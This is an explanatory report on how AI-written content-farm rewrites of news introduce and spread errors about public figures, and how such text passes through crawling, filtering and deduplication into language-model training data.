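# Content-farm rewrites of news and what language models come to believe about public figures

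## What content farms publish, and what it means for a model to believe a claim

A content farm is a website that publishes large amounts of cheap text to earn advertising money or spread propaganda. AI now writes most of that text. Content farms often publish rewrites, which are articles that restate another outlet's story in new words with no new reporting. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, much of which developers gather from the open web, where content farms also publish. A model can therefore learn a false statement about a person from a careless rewrite and repeat it to anyone who asks about that person.

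Public figures here are named people whom the news covers, from heads of state to local officials. They differ enormously in prominence, which here means how much text about a person exists in a model's training data. Thousands of reporters have written about a president, but a county commissioner may appear in only a dozen articles, so a handful of bad rewrites can make up a large share of everything written about them. The central question is whether a model believes what is true or what its training text repeats most. For a president the two mostly coincide, because so many outlets have printed the basic facts correctly. Bulk rewriting is one way that a false claim can become the most repeated one.

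### Rewriting and its neighbours

Copying is normal in the news business. In syndication, a wire agency such as Reuters sells a story to many outlets, which print it under licence, often word for word and with the agency's name on it. Portals such as Microsoft's MSN make similar deals to carry other publishers' articles, and Press Gazette reports that MSN has become one of the biggest sources of online revenue for titles such as *Hello!* and the *Daily Star*. Ordinary aggregators copy only a headline and perhaps a sentence or two, and link to the original. Syndication and aggregation both leave the wording largely unchanged, so any mistakes were usually already in the original.

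Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, interviewed Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist who has tracked AI-written news sites since early 2024. Manach found articles that were either translations from outlets such as Politico and Euronews or AI paraphrases of real journalists' work, reworded to avoid accusations of "duplicate content". Each rewording can introduce errors, because a program or a hurried writer restates facts without checking them.

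Propaganda sites resemble other content farms and fit the definition of one, but their falsehoods arise differently. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has linked 358 content farms to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that builds sites resembling local newspapers in the United States and Europe. Foreign states are not the only users of this tactic. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that target key US House races and that ChatGPT has drawn on in its responses. A propagandist wants a chosen claim to appear everywhere in the same form. One false claim repeated across many articles is a shared error. Farms that garble a story independently more often produce scattered errors, which are different false claims about the same fact, each in only a few articles. This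 distinction is less clear when one outlet copies another. A farm named CitizenWatchReport published a false story about two US senators' hotel spending in Ukraine, and Russian state media then amplified it, according to NewsGuard.

### How the sites make money

Most of the money comes from programmatic advertising, in which software places ads on web pages. The software does this regardless of a site's nature or quality, as Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues point out in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, so well-known brands end up paying for pages they have never seen. In October 2025 a farm calling itself "News 24" reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel a Super Bowl sponsorship it did not have. Expedia, AT&T and several other large companies had ads on the page.

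The operator's main problem is finding readers. According to Waugh (2025), in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, operators usually reach them through Google Discover, the feed of recommended stories in Google's app and on Android phones. When a reader taps on an article, the page loads with advertisements from Google's AdSense service, and the operator collects a share of the revenue. Frightening or scandalous headlines draw more taps, and the payment is the same whether the story is true or false. Manach told Jordaan that two operators made more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site on Discover. Waugh reports Google's response that its systems keep the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. Audience figures suggest that a great deal still gets through. *Les sites d'information générés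 par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (GESTE, 2026), an audience study by a French publishers' association and two partners, found that 232 mostly AI-generated news sites drew 23 million visitors in April 2026, nearly 40% of the French population, up from 15.7 million six months earlier. Google supplied over 60% of the traffic.

A second source of income requires hardly any readers. Search engines treat links to a site as a sign of its importance, so some operators run "link farms", clusters of sites that exist to link to paying customers and raise them in the rankings. The software that collects web pages for training language models can pick up text from these sites even if no person has ever opened the page.

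Both businesses earn more by publishing more, and with AI each extra article costs almost nothing. Manach has seen 500 articles appear under one byline in a day, including several versions of the same story to raise the odds of a recommendation. The number of websites that agree about a politician is a poor guide to the number of separate sources, because one person may run them all with a script. Tom's Guide's *The internet is dying* describes AutoBait, a network of more than 200 sites that appear independent but run on one automated system. The advertising-verification firm DoubleVerify uncovered the network. Manach estimates that fewer than 300 operators launched more than three quarters of the sites on his list.

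### How many there are

NewsGuard's first count, which Poynter dates to 1 May 2023, found 49 sites in seven languages. Its analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, then used text classification to confirm that AI had written most or all of a site, as the Harvard School of Public Health explains. This method finds operators careless enough to leave a chatbot's stock phrases in published articles. *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) gives a total of 1,121 sites by 11 November 2024. By March 2026 the total had reached 3,006, more than double the number a year before, and NewsGuard estimated that it was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.

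The method had changed by then. Software from Pangram Labs, which makes AI-text detectors, now flags sites where a substantial portion of the content appears to be AI-written, and NewsGuard's analysts review the results and remove false positives. A site counts if a substantial portion of its content is AI-written, it does not clearly disclose this, and its presentation would lead an average reader to assume that humans wrote it. The public tracker by Sadeghi and colleagues also requires strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. A site can meet all these conditions without copying anyone or printing anything false. The count therefore covers sites that publish AI text without clear disclosure, and an unknown share of them are content farms that rewrite news.

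Jordaan's article of July 2026 gives a later NewsGuard count of 3,749 sites. If that count was current at publication, NewsGuard had added fewer than 200 sites a month since March, well below the announced rate. But the article doesn't date the count, so the slowdown may not be real. Manach's list is far longer, with about 15,000 sites in French and some 1,500 in English. Manach distrusts automatic detectors and relies on circumstantial evidence: how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, whether the author exists, and which other sites share the same owner or advertising account. The list also includes link farms, a few of which have thousands of sites. The two totals measure different things, and NewsGuard's is best read as a minimum.

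### Brown Brothers Media

Brown Brothers Media is an example of this business at a large scale. Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, founded the company in the early 2020s around a few brands of their own, such as the blogs *Ideapod* and *Hack Spirit*. According to AV Club's *Read This*, the brothers moved to Vietnam, where living and labour were cheap, and paid gig workers across Southeast Asia to write inexpensive articles. Former insiders told the technology news site Futurism that the company dismissed a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI. Dupré (2026), in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*, found that the company bought more websites as it automated more heavily.

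*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes a company that bought established publications in fields such as space travel, parenting and business, and filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month across the network. The old names were worth buying because Google already ranked them well. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month, which AV Club notes would exceed NPR's traffic and come close to that of *The Washington Post*, though outsiders can hardly check the figure. The founder of one title, *VegOut*, sold it after about ten years and complained that the buyers had made it "just another AI-written content website".

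*Space Daily*, a space news site more than three decades old, had an estimated ten million monthly page views under its new owner. Tangermann (2026) found in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that two of its expert authors did not exist. The site had presented one, "Dr. Katherine Chen", as a former engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the other as a researcher at the European Space Agency, which told Futurism it had no record of him. The company admitted that before May 2026 it had used bylines that did not identify real people, some of them with invented credentials, and said that this was wrong.

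The company began deleting articles in bulk once Futurism started asking questions. On 30 September 2026, thirteen days after the main investigation appeared, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that the company had stopped publishing, at least for now. It also reported that the company's sites had often appeared at the very top of Google News's personalised tab with many slight variations on one story. By early October the sites had disappeared from Google News and were very hard to find through Google search, according to Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026).

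*Space Daily* had a trusted name and a long history, but neither guaranteed that its text was reliable, so any method that judges pages by their domain's reputation would have misjudged it. Chen's profile had been archived before the company removed it, so Tangermann could still link to a copy. A copy in a training collection would also survive the deletion. Page views cannot show whether any developer trained on these articles.

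### How a model learns from text

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. Developers begin with random weights and a training corpus, the collection of documents from which the model learns to predict text. They run the text through the model, compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and let an algorithm adjust all the weights slightly so that the actual token becomes more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the procedure drives down a single quantity, the loss:

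L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. The formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence changes the weights by the same rule as a true one.

Suppose that Dana Holt, an invented mayor, resigned after a budget dispute, and that ten articles in the training corpus contain the words "Holt resigned after a". Seven continue with "dispute" and three, wrongly, with "bribe". If the model assigns probability p to "dispute" and 1 − p to "bribe", its average loss at that point is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest when 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), so p = 0.7. The prediction with the lowest loss therefore gives each version a probability equal to its share of the training text, which is called frequency matching. If a content farm then adds twenty rewrites that say "bribe", the true version falls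 to seven articles in thirty, and its probability under the best prediction drops to about 0.23.

This arithmetic assumes an ideal learner and one repeated phrase, and real training differs in ways that could help or hurt Holt. Articles word the same event differently. The model may use the rest of a page, such as its style or the outlet's name, to predict "bribe" on one kind of site and "dispute" on another. A model with limited capacity may never store a fact about a minor official. After this stage, developers of production chatbots also train their models on examples and ratings of good answers, which affects when a chatbot hedges or declines to answer. The chatbot's answers also may not occur in proportion to the model's probabilities, since a chatbot that always picks the most likely continuation would turn a 70–30 split into the same answer every time.

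### Weights, retrieval and belief

A claim that a model has absorbed in this way is spread across its weights, which the model also uses for many other predictions. An editor can't correct it like an entry in a list of facts, and it stays there until someone retrains or alters the model. Many chatbots can also get information through retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages while answering and adds their text to the model's input alongside the user's question. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, and the fetched text is gone once the conversation ends.

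Changes on the web affect retrieval sooner than they affect what a model learned in training. When Google stopped showing the Brown Brothers sites, any chatbot that relied on Google's results would have stopped finding them within days, but a model already trained on their articles would have kept whatever it had learned. Similarly, a chatbot can retrieve a story published this morning and use it in an answer this afternoon, while the weights of a finished model contain nothing about it. The two routes also interact, because the model interprets a retrieved page using the same weights that store what it learned earlier about the person.

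Here a model believes a claim if it rates the claim as more probable than rival claims and relies on it across differently worded questions and tasks. This definition doesn't depend on any view about machine consciousness. The second condition is needed because a model might complete "Holt resigned after a" with "bribe" from memorised text alone. If it then answers "a budget dispute" when someone asks why the mayor left office, it has no settled belief in the bribe. If it also brings up the bribe when a user requests a short biography, or asks whether Holt would make a suitable treasurer for a charity, it believes the claim. Researchers look for beliefs with probes, which are test questions or comparisons of the probabilities that a model gives to rival statements. A single answer from a chatbot is weak evidence either way, because the answer may come from a retrieved page, and a refusal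 to discuss Holt can leave the underlying probabilities unchanged.

### From article to answer

A false claim begins when a rewrite gets a fact about Holt wrong. Other sites may copy the mistake or add their own. Programs called crawlers download the pages, and developers filter them before training. Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents, so it works against verbatim copies but may well miss reworded ones. A quality filter, a rule or classifier that keeps or drops documents according to how they read, removes much of the clumsiest text but can keep false claims that are fluently written. The model is then trained on the remaining text. The number of copies, the variety of their wording and the amount of competing text about Holt all affect whether the model comes to believe the claim. When the model answers a question, later training and any retrieved pages can suppress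 the claim or reinforce it. To trace a wrong answer back to the articles responsible, researchers use data attribution, a family of methods that estimate which training documents caused or support a model's output.

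## How a rewrite introduces errors about a person and how others copy them

Whoever rewrites a news story, whether a freelancer or a language model, usually has no other source. The original reporter knew which of two people was the defendant, whether anyone had proved the accusation, and when the events took place. The article may convey each of these points in only a word or two, and a rewrite that drops one of those words can make a true report false. Many of these errors are small changes to true sentences, so they look plausible to readers and to software.

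### Mistaken identity

In 2024 the district attorney's office of San Mateo County, California, posted on X about a local man it was prosecuting for murder. Hoodline, a network of local news sites that openly uses AI, turned the post into an article with a headline that began "San Mateo County DA charged with murder". Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* brought the mistake to light and included a Bluesky user's explanation of it. The software had apparently read the account's name, "San Mateo County District Attorney", and the first words of the post, the accused man's name, as one person's title and name. A quick search would have shown that the real district attorney was Stephen Wagstaffe. Hoodline added an editor's note that blamed a "typo", according to Futurism's *AI-Powered News Site Accidentally Accuses District Attorney of Murder* (2024).

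Hoodline's software worked from an accurate post, and its only error was incorrectly connecting a name and a title. Much of what a model can learn about a public figure from the news consists of similar connections between a person and an office, a crime or a place.

Places that share a name cause similar confusion. London News North, one of a group of AI-generated local news sites, published a story about plans to turn a school in Enfield into apartments for older people. Press Gazette found that the story seemed to come from a Connecticut newspaper and to be about Enfield, Connecticut, not the London borough (Tameez, *A group of AI-generated local news websites*, 2026). A mix-up like this can make one town's officials appear responsible for another town's decisions.

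At least three journalists had false author pages on centraljersey.com, with stories they did not write and photographs of other people. Reporters at the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn discovered this after watching several local sites for months (Deck, 2026, *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*). Few local reporters get much news coverage themselves, so a false author page could be a large part of what the web contains about them.

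### The wrong photograph

BNN Breaking was a Hong Kong-based site that published from 2022 to April 2024. The New York Times' *It Looked Like a Reliable News Site* (2024) describes how employees uploaded other outlets' articles to an AI tool, which paraphrased them for publication. At first the employees checked the results for errors. Soon the tool was producing hundreds or even thousands of stories a day, far more than they could check, and the founder told one employee to concentrate on the stories with the most readers. The tool also put employees' names on articles at random.

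One BNN article was about an Irish broadcaster on trial for alleged sexual misconduct. The original story did not name the man because a court order barred the media from doing so. BNN illustrated its version with a photograph of Dave Fanning, a well-known Irish radio presenter who was not involved in the case. The New York Times presumes that the software paired the text with a generic picture of a "prominent Irish broadcaster". MSN, which had a licence to carry BNN's stories, promoted the article, and it appeared for hours on the default homepage of Microsoft's Edge browser in Ireland. The story disappeared a day later. Fanning sued BNN and Microsoft for defamation in January 2024.

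Every sentence in such an article can be true, because the false claim comes from pairing the text with the picture. A model trained only on text might therefore learn nothing false about Fanning from it, unless a caption or file name included his name. Accurate coverage of the lawsuit later placed his name near the accusation, but included the correction. A text model can learn an error much more directly from a merged name like Hoodline's.

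### Allegations that turn into facts

Suppose a newspaper reports that a rival councillor accused Dana Holt, the invented mayor, of taking a bribe. If a rewrite drops the attribution to the councillor, the sentence becomes "Holt took a bribe". Dropping a qualifier has a similar effect, as when "may have taken" becomes "took".

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked for such errors in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's document assistant NotebookLM. The researchers gave the tools up to 300 news articles, court documents and academic papers about US efforts to ban TikTok, and one of them checked every sentence of the answers. Twelve of 40 answers contained at least one statement that the documents did not support. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they added their own interpretations or presented an opinion as fact, which the researchers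 call "attribution drift". In one case, a tool turned a senator's opinion from a hearing into an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. NotebookLM, which cites passages for its answers, made errors in 13% of them, compared with 40% for each of the other tools. The study covers only one topic and 40 answers, so it is better evidence for the kind of error than for its frequency. The tools were also answering questions, which is a slightly different task from rewriting an article.

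In a larger experiment on rewriting itself, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to restate 397 single-sentence scientific findings as if reporting them in *The New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the source or the rewrite expressed more certainty. It made each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties. People disagree a good deal about such judgements, but GPT-5.4-mini matched the consensus of human annotators better than the average annotator did.

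Depending on the model, between 44.3% and 75.3% of the news-style rewrites changed the certainty of the source. The same judge found a change in only 23.9% of sentences that human journalists had written about the same findings, though the comparison is rough because the journalists may have had more information than the one sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5 strengthened about half of the findings and weakened a quarter, often by replacing cautious wording with phrases such as "Researchers have discovered". Among larger models, Claude Opus 4.7 changed 55.7% of the findings, mostly by strengthening them. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, but it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them, so the drift towards certainty is common but not universal. On average, telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the level of certainty cut the rate of change from 64.3% to 41.9% and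 made strengthening and weakening about equally common.

None of these sentences accused anyone of anything, so the rates may not hold for news about people. A second part of the experiment is a little closer to such news because it used sentences from radiology reports, each about one patient. When the models paraphrased these, they changed the certainty in 24% to 38% of cases, well below their rates for scientific findings. Belem and colleagues suggest that models fall back on familiar phrasings for general scientific claims because their training data included many of them, but it included nothing about an individual patient. If they are right, rewrites might change the certainty less often in a story about an obscure mayor than in one about a famous politician. But telling the models to write like a newspaper raised the rate for most of them, and content farms give that instruction all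 the time.

### Dates, quotations and headlines

A missing date can make an old event look new. If police questioned Mayor Holt in 2014 and cleared the mayor the same year, a rewrite that omits the year can lead readers to think Holt is under investigation now. The New York Times found BNN stories that described specific events with no indication of where or when they happened.

BNN also published false quotations. A lawyer complained that one story contained invented quotations from him, and BNN responded by removing him from the article. It also backdated the article to before the publication of an opinion column that the lawyer believed was the source of the quotations.

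Established newspapers also make such errors. In 2026 *The New York Times* printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him, according to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*. A model trained on such an article would probably attribute the words to Poilievre, particularly because the outlet is usually reliable.

A headline can make a stronger claim than its story because its writer has to fit the claim into a few words. In an extreme example, the headline and opening of a Hoodline article accused the district attorney, but the text further down showed that the accused man was someone else. Techdirt's writer, who lives in the county, worked this out only by reading on. Anyone who saw just the headline in Google News, where the writer had found the story, would have missed the contradiction, as would a script that builds its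 rewrites from headlines.

Operators could try to catch such errors automatically with a language model. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) of the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei studied published corrections to learn what mistakes human journalists make, then tested whether language models could find similar ones. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of only 52% on articles with artificial errors. F1 combines the share of wrong words that the model found with the share of its alarms that were correct. Checking a rewrite against its source should be easier, as Hoodline's case suggests, but it takes time or money and brings in no extra readers.

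### Rewriting a rewrite

Content farms also rewrite one another's articles. The second rewriter usually hasn't seen the original report, so a mistake in the first rewrite carries over unless someone checks it, and the second rewrite can drop more details.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) measured this loss with an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. They passed it through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3 Flash, each with an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent, and repeated the process 100 times. On average, only 8.8 of the original's 26 tracked details survived, and most of the loss came within the first 20 steps. Basic elements such as names and places tended to persist, while quotations, hedges and attributions disappeared. This is bad for someone like Holt, because the name stays in the story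 longer than the words that limit the accusation. People who read the final versions rated them as more credible than the original but remembered fewer facts correctly. However, the instruction invites summarising, and few real stories are rewritten anywhere near 100 times.

In a related experiment by the same researchers, texts that began with different levels of certainty converged on moderate confidence. Over a chain of rewrites, a tentative accusation would therefore tend to become more certain, and a very confident one less so. Belem and colleagues found that certainty in scientific sentences shifted mostly at the first paraphrase and then levelled off, but in radiology sentences the shifts accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

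Earlier models lost facts in much the same way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of the model answered ten factual questions about the story, and its accuracy gradually fell. Some farms also translate articles from other languages, and translation distorts news too. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), errors built up as models repeatedly translated English news into another language and back. Tighter instructions and a lower "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, reduced the distortion. But the models that Belem and colleagues tested changed the certainty of claims more often when randomness was switched off.

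A rewriter who sees several conflicting accounts may behave differently from one who sees a single article. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) simulated small communities of AI writers that produced articles over five rounds. In every round, the writers received six copies of a false account and two of a correct one. From the third round, one group also received the articles its own members had just written, while a comparison group received more outside material instead. Across twelve facts and four models, the share of final articles containing the complete false claim was 7.29 percentage points higher in the group that reused its own work, but the share endorsing the claim outright was 8.33 points lower. Writers in that group were more likely to attribute the claim to others or leave the matter open.

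An article like that can be fair to its subject and still pass the false detail to the next writer, who may drop the attribution. Liu also tried replacing the false detail in the reused articles with vaguer wording. The writers repeated the falsehood about as often as before while the outside accounts still supplied it. This suggests that correcting one rewrite about Holt would do little if a dozen others stayed online. However, the simulation used a fixed ratio of three false accounts to every correct one, and an error about a real person would start from a different ratio.

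### Shared and scattered errors

The number of articles that contain an error depends on how often rewriters make mistakes and on which mistakes others copy. A small family tree of articles about why Holt left office shows the difference between these two factors. Each branch leads from an article to its rewrites.

```
Original: budget dispute (a rival alleges a bribe)
├── A: bribe
│   ├── A1: bribe
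│   │   ├── A3: bribe
│   │   └── A4: bribe
│   └── A2: bribe
├── B: ill health
├── C: dismissed by the council
└── D: budget dispute
```

Articles A, B and C each introduced a new mistake. The mistakes in B and C are scattered errors, each found in only one article. A's mistake became a shared error because four more articles copied it from A or A1. Of the nine articles, five give the bribe as the reason and only two give the true one. Without the four copies, the rewriters who worked from the original would have been just as careless, but the correct version would have been the most common, with two articles against one for each false version.

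Suppose that 40 sites each rewrite the original independently and that each has a 30% chance of getting the reason wrong. About 12 articles will be wrong, probably in several different ways, and about 28 will be right. Now suppose that one site rewrites the original, with the same 30% chance of error, and the other 39 copy that version faithfully. The expected number of wrong articles is still 12, but there is now a 30% chance that all 40 are wrong in the same way. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the first article, because the other 39 sites checked nothing. A model that matches frequencies still treats them as 40 occurrences, and one consistent claim is also easier to learn than several contradictory ones.

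Independent rewriters can still make the same error. Most of the models in the certainty experiment strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, so many separate rewrites of "may have taken a bribe" could become "took a bribe". A lost qualifier is therefore more likely to become a shared error than an invented illness is. Sites that run the same software on the same source could also repeat a mistake like Hoodline's without seeing one another's work.

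It is hard for an outsider to tell which stories were copied from which. One researcher reviewed more than 1,000 BNN stories and concluded that a quarter came from five sites, including Reuters and the BBC. *The Washington Post*, *Politico* and *The Guardian* also linked to BNN's stories, and a reader who followed one of those links could easily have taken BNN for a separate source.

### How stories move between sites

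Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, tried to reconstruct such trees for much of the English-language news. They collected 29 million articles from 4,076 sites between January 2022 and July 2023. They classed 2,061 sites as reliable, 1,012 as mixed and 1,003 as unreliable, mostly using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. They split the articles into passages of up to 100 words and used a language model to group passages with similar meanings, which produced about 146,000 stories. They then used an algorithm called NETINF to estimate which sites had copied which. It assumes that each site picked up a story from exactly one other site, and it searches for the network of links that best explains the order of publication.

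The table shows where each group of sites got the stories it picked up from others. The last column covers only the 6,762 stories on which unreliable sites published more articles than either of the other groups.

| Sites that picked up the stories | From reliable sites (all stories) | From unreliable sites (all stories) | From unreliable sites (stories they dominated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 60% | 10% | 44% |
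| Mixed | 43% | 13% | 53% |
| Unreliable | 32% | 27% | 75% |

Most news spread from reliable and mixed sites, and unreliable sites took more of their stories from reliable sites than from one another. But in the small set of stories that unreliable sites dominated, 44% of what reliable sites picked up came from unreliable ones. Reliable sites took nearly eight days longer than the average delay to pick up stories from unreliable sites.

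Among reliable sites, Yahoo was the most common source of copied stories, and it was also among the most influential sites for the stories that unreliable outlets dominated. Yahoo News mainly gathers other publishers' reports, so readers can learn little from its name on a page about who did the reporting. The researchers also found 338 sites with local-sounding names, such as southindynews.com, that all belonged to one company, Metric Media, and largely repeated the same text. A false sentence about a governor in that text would appear on hundreds of sites as soon as it was published.

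These percentages measure how stories spread, and Hanley and colleagues did not check whether any story was true. A site can also pick up a story to refute it. Anti-vaccine stories influenced Science-Based Medicine more than any other reliable site, and it often quotes anti-vaccine material in its reporting. The average delay between an article and its supposed copy was 38 days, which is far too long for a content farm's rewrite, so many of the supposed copies are probably later coverage of the same subject. The labels also rate whole sites, so a publication that Brown Brothers Media had taken over could keep its good rating for some time.

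Most of the data also predates the large growth in AI-written sites, which can copy much faster and reword the text. And because NETINF relies on publication dates, if a publisher backdates a copied article, as BNN did with the lawyer's story, the reconstructed tree could show the copy as the source of the original.

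## Which copies reach the training data

A false article about Mayor Holt can change a model's weights only if a crawler downloads it and the developer's software then keeps it. Most companies treat their selection methods as trade secrets, so the best evidence comes from open datasets. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents how the AI company Hugging Face built FineWeb, an English collection of 15 trillion tokens. The raw pages came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the public web since 2007 and publishes each crawl as a separate snapshot. The first version of FineWeb drew on 96 snapshots.

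### Which sites let crawlers in

A website can publish a file named robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check. The study covered rules about 63 AI-related programs, including Common Crawl's crawler. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones completely barred at least one of these programs. Among all working sites, the figures are about 58% and 7%. Many misinformation sites have no robots.txt file, which crawlers may treat as permission.

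The gap between reputable and misinformation sites in barring AI crawlers is recent. Only 23% of reputable sites barred an AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its own. That share reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. FineWeb is built from Common Crawl, whose crawler 48% of reputable sites and 3% of misinformation sites barred in May 2025.

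These rules are requests from site owners, and crawlers can ignore them. News outlets reported in June 2024 that the AI search company Perplexity's crawler had disobeyed such rules. The next month, 26 reputable sites that had given it partial access barred it entirely. Some sites also refuse connections from crawlers. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused them, so this measure shows no gap between the groups for that crawler. A publisher that bars crawlers may also sell its articles to developers, as the German group Axel Springer has done with OpenAI. Such deals mostly involve large publishers and may put good reporting about a head of state back into the training data, but the local paper that covered Holt probably has no deal.

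Misinformation sites also differ from content farms. Human raters had judged the sites in the sample unreliable or conspiratorial, while a newly launched farm has no rating. Farms probably bar AI crawlers as rarely as misinformation sites do, because they have little original work to protect, but the study did not test this.

Some evidence suggests that publishers opting out of crawling changes the training data. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted FineWeb's pages from state media, separating independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, from outlets under government control. The controlled outlets' share of these English pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when pages from independent outlets fell several-fold and pages from controlled outlets changed far less. They attribute this to publishers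 opting out. They applied 2025 labels to every year, but labels from 2022 give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

State media made up only 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025, and a government-controlled outlet can report a resignation accurately. Still, the same thing could happen to coverage of Holt. If the newspaper that broke the story blocks crawlers and the content farms that rewrote it don't, the corpus contains only the rewrites. Older snapshots still include what the newspaper published before it opted out, so the loss mainly affects coverage of recent events and of people new to public life.

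*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) examined what developers lose by honouring opt-outs. Ten of the largest news sites they would have to drop, including the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*, contributed about one billion tokens in total. That is a very small share of a corpus of trillions, but these outlets do much of the original reporting that content farms rewrite.

The supply of AI text is growing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They used pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text, to correct for false positives. In August 2026, about 24% of all pages and 33% of English-only pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. Nearly four-fifths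 of the increase since 2021 came from sites with few links from important sites. These figures include pages such as a small business's home page edited with a chatbot, so the share that belongs to content farms must be lower. A content farm that buys an established title, as Brown Brothers Media did, would count among the better-linked sites.

### From web page to plain text

Common Crawl stores the code of each page, so developers have to extract the readable text. Penedo and colleagues used a program called trafilatura, which is designed to keep the main text and discard menus and other boilerplate. This step removes photographs. Most programmatic advertisements are not in the stored code at all, because a browser loads them only after the page has arrived. A content farm's articles can therefore enter the corpus without most of the ads that fund the site.

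FineWeb's first filters removed sites on a blocklist, pages that a classifier did not recognise as English, and pages with too much repetition or other signs of unnatural text. The blocklist covers adult sites but not unreliable news. About 36 trillion tokens remained after these filters. Before publishing the dataset, Hugging Face also masked email and public IP addresses, but left people's names and the claims about them in place.

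### How deduplication treats a rewrite

Websites often publish the same text with small differences, so a search for identical pages misses many copies. FineWeb's method looks instead at how many five-word sequences two documents have in common. If A and B are the sets of sequences in the two documents, their Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in both together:

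J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentence "Mayor Dana Holt resigned on Tuesday after a dispute over the city budget" has 13 words and therefore nine five-word sequences. Changing "dispute" to "row" alters five of them, so the two versions share four of 14 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.29. One changed word matters much less in a longer text. In a 500-word article, about 14 scattered substitutions lower the similarity to 0.75, and about 53 lower it to 0.3. An article reworded throughout could easily fall below 0.3.

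Nobody can compare every pair among billions of documents, so developers estimate the similarity with MinHash. A hash function turns each five-word sequence into a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same sequence. MinHash keeps only the smallest number from each document. Every distinct sequence in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two documents' minimums match only if the sequence with that number occurs in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity, s.

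Penedo and colleagues repeated this with 112 hash functions and sorted the results into 14 buckets of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one bucket. A given bucket matches with probability s⁸ and fails with probability 1 − s⁸, and all 14 fail with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. The chance of catching the pair is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

For s = 0.75, s⁸ is about 0.10 and P is about 77%. The table gives other values.

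| Similarity of the two documents | Chance that FineWeb treats them as duplicates |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% |

MinHash is likely to catch a light edit but almost always misses a thorough rewrite. Using more computing power to run more hash functions does not help. The older dataset RefinedWeb used 9,000, which Penedo and colleagues describe as 450 buckets of 20, though RefinedWeb's own paper says 20 buckets of 450. With 450 buckets, a pair of pages with a similarity of 0.75 has about the same chance of removal as in FineWeb, but at 0.5 the chance falls from 5% to about 0.04%. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that MinHash is best at finding pages built from a template, such as filler text for search engines that recurs across many sites. It would probably reduce the text shared by hundreds of Metric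 Media sites to a few copies.

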